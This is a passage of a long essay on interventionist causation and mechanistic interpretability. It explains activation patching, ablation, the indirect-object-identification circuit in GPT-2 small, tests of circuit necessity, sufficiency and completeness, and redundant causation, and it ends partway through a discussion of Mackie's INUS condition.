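# Necessity, Sufficiency and Interventionist Causation in Claims about Neural Network Circuits

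## How patching experiments work and what interventionists mean by a cause

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of parts that together carry out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which they change the activity of one part during a run and record what happens to the output. When restoring a part's activity also restores a lost output, researchers often call that part the mechanism behind the behaviour.

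That last step, from an experiment to a causal explanation, is a kind of inference that philosophers of science have long studied. Interventionism, the account closest to laboratory practice, holds that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, equates mechanistic interpretability with extracting causal graphs from networks.

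### A transformer as a system of causes

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each token position has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which at first encodes only the token and its position. The layers then modify this vector in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each position separately.

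As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, heads and MLP layers deal with the residual stream in the same way. Each computes a result from the stream's present value and adds that result back in, and all communication between layers runs through the stream. If x is the stream as it enters an attention layer, and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of that layer's heads, then the stream leaves the layer as

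x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard test case in this literature. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace that term and leave the others alone, and the later layers then recompute from the altered sum. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction in the vector space.

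Such a system fits the structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model has one equation for each variable, Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and Uᵢ for everything the model leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so it is possible to disrupt one without disrupting the others. The operation do(Xᵢ = x) replaces the equation for Xᵢ with Xᵢ = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

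Setting a variable differs from observing it. James Woodward illustrates this with a barometer in *Causation and Manipulability*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Atmospheric pressure causes both the barometer's reading X and the storm Y. A low reading therefore raises the probability of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. If do(X = x) means setting X to x, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), while P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y).

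Correlations can leave open whether one variable affects another. Suppose that Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, so that X affects Z both directly and through Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The rewritten system fits every observation of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the original. But intervening on Y would change Z in the original system and not in the rewritten one, so only that intervention can distinguish them.

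Probing, which involves training a classifier to read some property off a network's activity, faces the same difficulty. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Likewise, successful decoding does not show that anything later in the network uses the information.

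The structural equations of a neural network are already known, whereas for most systems in science, finding them is the hard part. Mueller and colleagues note that a network's computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. The code and trained weights specify every equation, and for a given input there is no unexplained remainder U.

### One experiment, step by step

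*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that much of the later debate uses. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. A simple rule solves every such prompt: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

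The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library built for these experiments, reports logits of 18.09 for Mary and 15.35 for John on a similar sentence. The difference, 2.74, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the model assigns Mary about 15 times the probability of John (70 per cent against 4.5). Taking the difference also cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of parts of the network that detect that a name should come next.

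Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own set of prompts and studies the failures.

Activation patching needs two prompts that match except in the detail under study. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, both prompts open with "After John and Mary went to the store". In the clean prompt, Mary then gives a bottle of milk, so the right answer is John. In the corrupted prompt, John gives it, so the right answer is Mary. The measure throughout is the logit of John minus the logit of Mary. The experiment then takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda,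 2023) describes as follows.

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activity of its components. The logit difference here is 4.276.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.738. The model is working normally; it favours Mary because for this prompt Mary is correct.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activity with the value saved from the clean run. Everything before that component stays as it was in the corrupted run, and everything after it recomputes.

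The restored fraction expresses the result on a common scale:

restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator in this example is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. Suppose patching a certain head raises the logit difference from −2.738 to a hypothetical 2.873. The numerator is then 5.611, and the restored fraction is 0.80. A fraction of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the whole clean difference. Results can fall outside that range. Zhang and Nanda obtained 1.04 when they restored one whole class of IOI heads at once.

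The restored fraction measures how far a patch moves the logit difference, and it can rise without changing the model's answer. In this pair of prompts, the two names are equally likely when the logit difference is zero, which corresponds to a restored fraction of 2.738 / 7.014, or 0.39. A patch that restores 30 per cent therefore still leaves Mary ahead of John.

The TransformerLens demonstration applies the procedure to the residual stream at every layer and token position. At first only the position of the repeated name matters. Then heads in layers 7 and 8 move the relevant information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda cautions that a similar sweep shows where the information about the repeated name travels but not what the network computes with it.

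A sweep of this kind also cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, such as that the text is English or that a person should receive the milk. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other prompt pairs for IOI that expose different things. Swapping the two names throughout, so that "John and Mary … John" becomes "Mary and John … Mary", changes the indirect object from Mary to John but leaves it in second place. Patching between those prompts traces which name is the indirect object, but not its position in the sentence. Replacing all the names reveals every component relevant to the task. A patching result therefore always concerns a particular contrast between inputs.

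The copying can also run in either direction. Denoising, the version just described, puts clean activity into a corrupted run to test which component is sufficient to restore the output while the rest of the network works as usual. Noising puts corrupted activity into a clean run to test which component is necessary to maintain the output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

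### Ablations and circuits

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with the value from a matched prompt. The crudest form sets the component's activity to zero. Zeroing one attention head in GPT-2's first layer with TransformerLens raised the model's average prediction error (its loss) on a sentence about language processing from 3.999 to 5.453. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activity over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activity on another input.

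Wang and colleagues preferred the mean to zero because, they argued, zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which erases information about who gave what to whom but keeps information about the grammar. The choice among these methods can change a result.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues test what a circuit does without the rest of the network by ablating everything outside it and recording the output. Their IOI circuit contains 26 attention heads. In outline, duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads carry that information to the last position, where they reduce the name-mover heads'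 attention to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name into the output.

The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, the second the head). On average they give the indirect object 0.59 of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, the team applied each head's weights to a name and looked for that name among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared there more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, and less than 20 per cent for an average head. Other heads take over some of this work when the name movers are ablated.

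### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Woodward's interventionism, set out at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003), gives causal words such as "restore" and "carry out" a definite meaning. Earlier philosophers held that A causes B if a free agent could bring about B by bringing about A. Woodward objects that an experiment can mislead even when the experimenter acts freely. For example, an experimenter might read the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle's position would still be correlated with storms, though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because receiving treatment encourages them.

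Woodward therefore places conditions on the manipulation itself and makes no mention of people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an intervention I on X with respect to Y must satisfy four of them:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its previous causes.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The useless drug fails here.
- M3: I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The barometer experimenter fails here.
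- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

Overwriting a head's output meets these conditions almost by construction. The saved vector replaces whatever the head would have computed. The researcher changes nothing else directly, so any change in the model's output has to pass through that head's place in the sum. The runs with and without the overwrite use the same corrupted prompt, so no difference in the prompt can explain the result. Earlier layers and neighbouring heads keep their corrupted values. Later components change, which M4 permits because they lie on the path from the head to the model's output.

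An old objection to interventionist theories is that they are circular, because they define an intervention in causal terms. Woodward accepts that his account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But to test whether X causes Y, an experimenter needs to know how the intervention relates to X and to the other routes into Y, and does not need to know beforehand whether X causes Y. That background knowledge is hard to get in medicine, but in a neural network it can be read from the wiring diagram.

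On the interventionist account, a gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of its death, because watering would have changed the outcome. Theories that require energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect deny this. Circuit researchers follow Woodward in practice when they include S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit because those heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name.

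### Kinds of cause

The size of a causal effect, on Woodward's preferred definition, is a difference between two interventions. It is the value Y would take if X were x, minus the value Y would take if X were x′, in background circumstances B:

effect = Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B)

B is needed because in a non-linear system the same change in X can have a large effect in one setting and none in another. The numerator of the restored fraction has this form, where x is the head's clean activity, x′ is its corrupted activity, and B is the rest of the corrupted run. The denominator is the effect of changing the whole prompt, so a restored fraction of 0.80 means that restoring one head in the corrupted run has 80% of that effect. Noising swaps the same two values in the clean run, and this difference in background alone can change the result. Because a transformer is non-linear, the fractions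 for separate heads also need not add up to 1.

Woodward also distinguishes causes by the routes along which they act. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. It is a direct cause if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed. A variable can be a direct cause without being a total cause. For example, suppose Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, which adds 6 to Y, but the direct route from X subtracts 6. Intervening on X alone therefore never changes Y, so X is not a total cause. With Z held fixed, raising X by 1 lowers Y by 6, so X is a direct cause. X is also what Woodward calls a contributing cause along the route through Z.

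Ordinary activation patching lets every later component respond, so it measures total effects. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure effects along a chosen route, by passing a head's altered activity only to selected receivers. They found the name movers by patching each head's path to the logits while keeping the change from passing through any other head. MLP layers could still respond, so "direct" in their results means "through no other attention head". Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the researcher includes.

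Head A may affect the output through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's contribution and boosts or cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish these two arrangements, while ordinary patching cannot. Cancellation is plausible in GPT-2 small, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 write against the correct name. A component with no total effect may therefore still have substantial effects along particular paths.

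Causal claims can be about kinds of events or about single events. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about kinds, or type causation, while "Jones's smoking caused Jones's lung cancer" is a claim about one event, or token causation. Token causation can hold even where the simple test fails. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one gunman shoots the victim while a second stands ready and would have fired if the first had not. The victim would still have died without the first shot. To identify the first gunman as the cause, we hold fixed the fact that the second did not fire, and then ask what difference the first shot makes.

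Both sorts of claim occur in work on circuits, often in the same paragraph. Patching one pair of prompts supports a claim about what a head did on that occasion. "The name movers copy the indirect object" is a general claim that rests on averages over many prompts. Individual prompts can vary widely around those averages. In TransformerLens's test of eight IOI prompts, the logit difference ranged from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of 3.55.

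### An ideal case, and a question

Neuroscientists intervene with drugs, electrical stimulation, gene knockouts and light-sensitive neurons, and each of these tools can disturb more than its target. Woodward also discusses causes that nobody could manipulate cleanly, such as the moon's position, which affects the tides. Any real process that moved the moon, such as shifting another massive body, might also affect the tides directly. Researchers avoid these problems in a neural network because they can read every variable, set any of them to any value, repeat a run exactly, and test every component in turn. Interventionism should therefore work at least as well for neural networks as it does anywhere else.

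The same control makes it easy for a component to count as a cause. Under Woodward's definition, a component is a total cause of the output if some intervention on it changes the output, and almost any attention head can be set to some value that shifts the logits a little. A complete list of such causes would come close to describing the whole network. Millière and Buckner observe that even a full mathematical description of a language model would not by itself explain what the model does in a given context. Researchers who name a mechanism select from among these causes and need a reason for their selection.

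The reason they give most often is restoration. Nanda regards showing that a component is sufficient to restore an answer as much stronger evidence than showing only that it matters. On Woodward's terms, the hypothetical head that restored 80 per cent of the logit difference is a total cause of that difference, for this pair of prompts and against this corrupted background. But, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, the activity copied into it came from a run in which every earlier component was also clean, so the patch may carry the results of computation done by many other components. A second head might restore just as much, and removing the first from a clean run might not reduce the logit difference. Someone who calls the first head "the mechanism" is claiming more than that it is a cause, and the dispute is over what else they are claiming and whether a restored output can ever establish it.

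## The view that a mechanism is whatever passes the necessity and sufficiency tests

Most circuit researchers work with this view but seldom set it out as a theory. It holds that a component belongs to the mechanism if changing it changes the behaviour, and that a circuit is the mechanism if the behaviour survives without the rest of the network and disappears without the circuit. A single restored output is therefore only initial evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

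### The case for the tests

Millière and Buckner defend interventions by comparing them with benchmarks and probes. An intervention can refute a false hypothesis about how a network is organised, because the hypothesis predicts what the intervention will do. It is doubtful whether benchmark scores or probe results are strong enough to do this, since a model can score well because its training data contained the questions, and a probe can decode information that the network never uses.

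One of their examples concerns BERT, an early language model from Google, and sentences such as "the keys that the man holds are old", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's internal representation of the verb to mark it wrongly as inside the clause, or shifted the representation the opposite way, towards marking the verb as outside. If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose between "is" and "are", the first change should raise its error rate and the second should lower it. There is no reason to expect either effect if the boundary can be decoded from the representation but BERT doesn't use it.

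Knowing a mechanism should also help people predict and control a system, and knowing the IOI circuit helped to some extent. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The team conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

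According to Millière and Buckner, one successful patch suggests that a component holds information the network uses to produce the output, but researchers must still validate the suspected circuit with further interventions. So the working view is most plausible as a claim about whole circuits that have passed several tests.

### Four claims and their experiments

"Necessary and sufficient" covers at least four claims, and each needs its own experiment.

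| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to restore | Put a component's clean activity into a corrupted run and let the rest of the network work as usual | The output returns |
| Sufficient alone | Run the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated | The behaviour survives |
| Necessary | Run the clean prompt with the component or circuit removed | The behaviour disappears |
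| Complete (nothing outside the circuit matters) | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, for every choice of parts | The two keep behaving alike |

An invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how much the first two claims can differ. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts contain random words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising only the head or only the vector for "Peace" does not. Noising any of these parts destroys the answer. The neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the output, but it is not sufficient alone, because it would have nothing to respond to if the head and the two words were ablated.

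A circuit can also pass the necessity and sufficiency tests without being complete. Suppose a component B produces the output whenever A₁ or A₂ is active, and both are active on the clean prompt. The circuit {A₁, B} is sufficient because A₁ can activate B alone, and necessary because removing the circuit removes B. By the working view's standard it is the mechanism, yet it leaves out A₂, which also activates B. The circuit {A₂, B} passes the same two tests. To expose the omission, a researcher has to remove A₁ from both the circuit and the full network. The circuit then fails, while the network still produces the output through A₂ and B.

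The same difficulty can arise in real networks. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size. They found that ablating a second set of heads that barely overlapped with the first did at least as much damage as ablating the first.

### AND, OR and additive gates

The direction of patching determines which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. An AND gate is active only if both its inputs are, and an OR gate is active if at least one is. The inputs, A₁ and A₂, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

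| Run | A₁ | A₂ | A₁ AND A₂ | A₁ OR A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A₁ (in the clean run) | 0 | 1 | 0: output lost | 1: no change |
| Noising A₂ | 1 | 0 | 0: output lost | 1: no change |
| Noising both | 0 | 0 | 0: output lost | 0: output lost |
| Denoising A₁ (in the corrupted run) | 1 | 0 | 0: no change | 1: output restored |
| Denoising A₂ | 0 | 1 | 0: no change | 1: output restored |
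| Denoising both | 1 | 1 | 1: output restored | 1: output restored |

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. Each AND input is therefore necessary but not sufficient to restore the output, while each OR input is sufficient but not necessary. Whether each OR input counts as a cause is a separate question. Readers may see these labels reversed in print, with "sufficient" applied to noising. That is wrong, because each OR input is sufficient to restore the output, yet noising either one alone changes nothing.

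Patching a single input always leaves one input on and the other off, whether the researcher noises or denoises. Noising A₁ and denoising A₂ produce the same state, but the researcher compares it with the clean run when noising and with the corrupted run when denoising.

In a transformer, an AND gate might be a later head that depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate might be a pair of redundant heads. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a third arrangement also matters, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In their toy model, A₁ contributes 1 and A₂ contributes 1.5, so the clean output is 2.5 and the output with both inputs removed is 0. Noising A₁ lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, a loss of 40 per cent. Denoising A₁ raises it from 0 to 1, which restores 40 per cent. For A₂, both figures are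 60 per cent.

Both directions therefore detect both inputs of an additive gate and give matching estimates of each input's contribution. But the words "necessary" and "sufficient" fit this case badly, because a researcher who set the threshold at half the output would call A₂ both necessary and sufficient and A₁ neither, although both inputs contribute to the output in the same way.

Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising, and Chen and colleagues analyse how such searches handle an OR gate with two inputs, A₁ and A₂. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the output barely changes. If it removes A₁ first, the output doesn't change, so it discards A₁. Removing A₂ as well makes the output collapse, so it keeps A₂. If it started with A₂, it would keep A₁ instead. A faster method, which estimates the effect of each connection while all the others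 stay intact, finds neither.

Their remedy is to search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. They label a connection AND if it turns up only under noising, OR if it turns up only under denoising, and additive if it turns up under both. To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but did little damage for OR gates. For additive gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The gates also fit the known IOI circuit. AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job, such as several heads that all feed one S-Inhibition head.

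The team then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by combining both directions hurt the model's performance more than removing one found by noising alone. Repeated combined searches also produced more similar circuits than repeated noising searches did. For example, using a method that learns which connections to keep, the team found that two 1,000-connection noising circuits for IOI differed on average by about 90 more connections than two combined circuits did.

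The circuits' performance in isolation hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The gate analysis predicts this result, because one input of each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. A test of sufficiency alone therefore cannot show that the other input is missing. The gate labels are less secure, because they depend on the two searches returning circuits of about the same size. A larger noising circuit would contain additive connections that the comparison would mislabel as AND. The proportions of the three gates also varied widely with the search method.

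### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had encountered the OR problem in 2022, when other heads took over after they removed the name movers. They responded with three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C∖K the circuit with the set of components K removed.

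Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46, against a full logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. This tests only sufficiency. The team removed only attention heads and left every MLP layer in place. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient without the other heads only if the MLPs stay in place.

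Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model stay alike under damage:

for every K ⊆ C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

This condition contains two of the earlier claims. If K is empty, it reduces to faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, it requires the rest of the model to do no better than an empty circuit, which means that C is necessary. The choices of K in between rule out a circuit such as {A₁, B}.

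Those choices also make the criterion hard to test. A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so the team could only test a sample. Removing random sets, or whole classes of heads such as the name movers, produced small gaps. But when the team built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the team's strictest test, because removing some sets of heads affects the circuit and the model very differently. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

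Minimality asks whether every component v earns its place:

for every v in C, there should be some K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The test includes the set K because components can be redundant. Removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other is present, so the test first removes the other. For every head in the IOI circuit, there was some K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, though for some heads the change was not much larger.

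A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that write against the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so ranking by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. Yet removing heads at random or a whole class at a time easily showed that it was incomplete. A claim that a circuit is necessary or complete is also a claim about everything the rest of the network could do, so it arguably needs a stronger kind of evidence than a claim of sufficiency.

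### Statistical tests of circuits

Judging whether a score such as 87 per cent is good enough requires a standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to supply standards in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by turning the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the criteria describe an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, |P(Δ > 0) − ½| should be below a tolerance, which they set at 0.1.
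- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the scores of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing connections from those.

They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, from transformers built to run a known program, and passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "AB … A" it predicts B), passed independence and minimality. A circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation passed minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, as did the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year.

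The equivalence test is strict enough to fail a circuit that always scores slightly below the model, however small the gap. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

They therefore added two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and these showed that the circuits, though imperfect, are far from arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

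One team tested circuits for the IOI and greater-than tasks by replacing their activity with activity from a matched corrupted prompt. Removing the entire model this way did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced the activity with zeros. They concluded that the effect of removal is not enough to assess a circuit.

Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that every head contributes, but they used a different test. They removed heads rather than connections, and they removed possible substitutes first. If a circuit contains both inputs of an OR gate, each input passes Wang and colleagues' 2022 test but fails Shi and colleagues' 2024 test. Choosing between the two definitions of minimality therefore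 partly means deciding whether a redundant component belongs to the mechanism.

### A case in which the two scores differ

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report separate necessity and sufficiency scores for circuits in Mamba, the state-space model that preceded Mamba-2. They identified one group of circuits with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activity as a small number of active features, and another group with probes. The autoencoder circuits scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and the probe circuits scored 0.55 and 0.42. Mohan and colleagues infer that no circuit is "sufficient in isolation" and that Mamba's computation is distributed over many circuits that work together.

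They measured sufficiency by activation patching, which leaves the rest of the network working, so their score measures whether the circuit is sufficient to restore or transfer an output, not whether it is sufficient alone. To test that, they would have had to ablate everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a model of protein sequences predicts the start of a protein, sets every component outside the proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. It treats patching between clean and corrupted runs as a separate experiment.

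The gap between the necessity score (0.72) and the sufficiency score (0.58) is also hard to interpret. The first measures how much performance falls when activity is set to zero, and the second measures how much the output's probabilities change when activity from another input is inserted. The gap may exist because zeroing is more disruptive. If the gap is real, it fits the conclusion that circuits cooperate, since a component that feeds an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient to restore the output. But a partial sufficiency score also fits a circuit that supplies a little over half of a simple sum. These two scores are therefore not enough to show that Mamba's computation is distributed, though it may well be.

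### The triviality objection

A transformer computes its logits from the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token position. Copying that whole vector from the clean run into the corrupted run therefore reproduces the clean logits exactly, giving a restored fraction of 1. Copying the corrupted vector into the clean run replaces the clean logits with the corrupted ones. The final residual stream is thus both sufficient to restore the behaviour and necessary for it, for every task and every transformer, but nobody would call it the mechanism for finding indirect objects.

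The same problem arises at every layer. The residual streams at all positions in a layer together determine everything that follows, so patching all of them restores the output. Similarly, if the two prompts differ in a single name, patching the input vector for that name turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Perfect restoration in these cases follows from the order of the computation and requires no discovery about the task. The objection also applies to a late head that only passes on an answer worked out by earlier components.

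The final residual stream fails the test of being sufficient on its own, because it contains nothing useful once everything that writes to it has been ablated. But the whole network passes trivially, since it is sufficient on its own, necessary and complete. Defenders of the working view reply that a mechanism must also be minimal, which excludes the whole network and any circuit with idle parts. Not every researcher can give this reply, because much of the literature does not claim to have found the smallest circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe.

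Minimality also fails to exclude components that merely come late in the computation. In the "Nobel Peace" example, a single neuron restores the answer, and no set of components could be smaller. But naming only that neuron leaves out the head that brings the two words together. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising succeeds as soon as it restores one complete cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts through which all the relevant information passes. Noising everything outside a set of components preserves the answer only if that set contains the full circuit. In their example, restoring two paths is enough for denoising, but noising has to leave three intact.

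The better reply is to treat a late component as the start of the search. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. After finding the name movers, they used path patching to find four S-Inhibition heads that influence the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They then traced those heads' information to four earlier heads, two that detect a repeated token directly and two that detect it by matching a sequence.

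At that stage they could also ask what kind of information the earlier heads pass on, which patching the final residual stream could not have revealed. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that differed in where John's name first appeared. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8 per cent as large. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, with very little information about which name it was.

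Tracing backwards answers the triviality objection but weakens the working view, because the explanation now depends on the signals sent between components as well as on which components pass the tests. Tracing also has the same weakness as noising, because Wang and colleagues looked for paths whose corruption lowered the logit difference in an otherwise clean run. If two earlier heads send the same signal and either is enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and the search can miss both.

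## The view that redundant components are causes too

A rival to the working view holds that two heads sending the same signal are both causes, even if either alone would have been enough. On this view, a component can cause an output that does not depend on it, so ablating one component at a time misses real causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes such redundancy as ubiquitous in both artificial and biological networks, and argues that anyone who applies an interventionist theory to them has to deal with it.

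### Overdetermination and preemption

The idea behind single ablations got its modern form from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted and inherit its problems.

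In the best-known problem, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and each is heavy enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering depends on neither throw, and on Lewis's 1973 account neither is a cause. This is an example of overdetermination, in which two or more causes act at once and each is enough for the effect without the others.

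Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but only Suzy's rock broke it. This is preemption, in which only one factor produces the effect, though another would have produced it otherwise. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer 2003) treats both preemption and overdetermination, in which the redundant factors have equal causal status, as forms of redundant causation. Mueller classifies backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated, as a case of preemption.

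### Four tests on one small network

A network with two internal components is enough to compare the main accounts. The input X is 0 or 1, the components A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Suppose that X = 1, so that A, B and Y are all 1. The question is what caused Y to be 1.

Courts often apply the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so Y stays at 1 and A is not a but-for cause. The same reasoning rules out B. Y changes to 0 if A and B are both set to 0, or if X is. The test therefore counts the input X as a cause of the output Y, but not either of the components that carried the signal, which is an odd result for anyone looking for a mechanism.

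**Mackie's INUS condition.** Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, began with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could have started a fire too. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. It was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient, and the initials give the name INUS. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some R and S,

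(A and R) or S

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor R is sufficient by itself. Here R stands for the other things the short circuit needed, and S for every other way the fire could have started.

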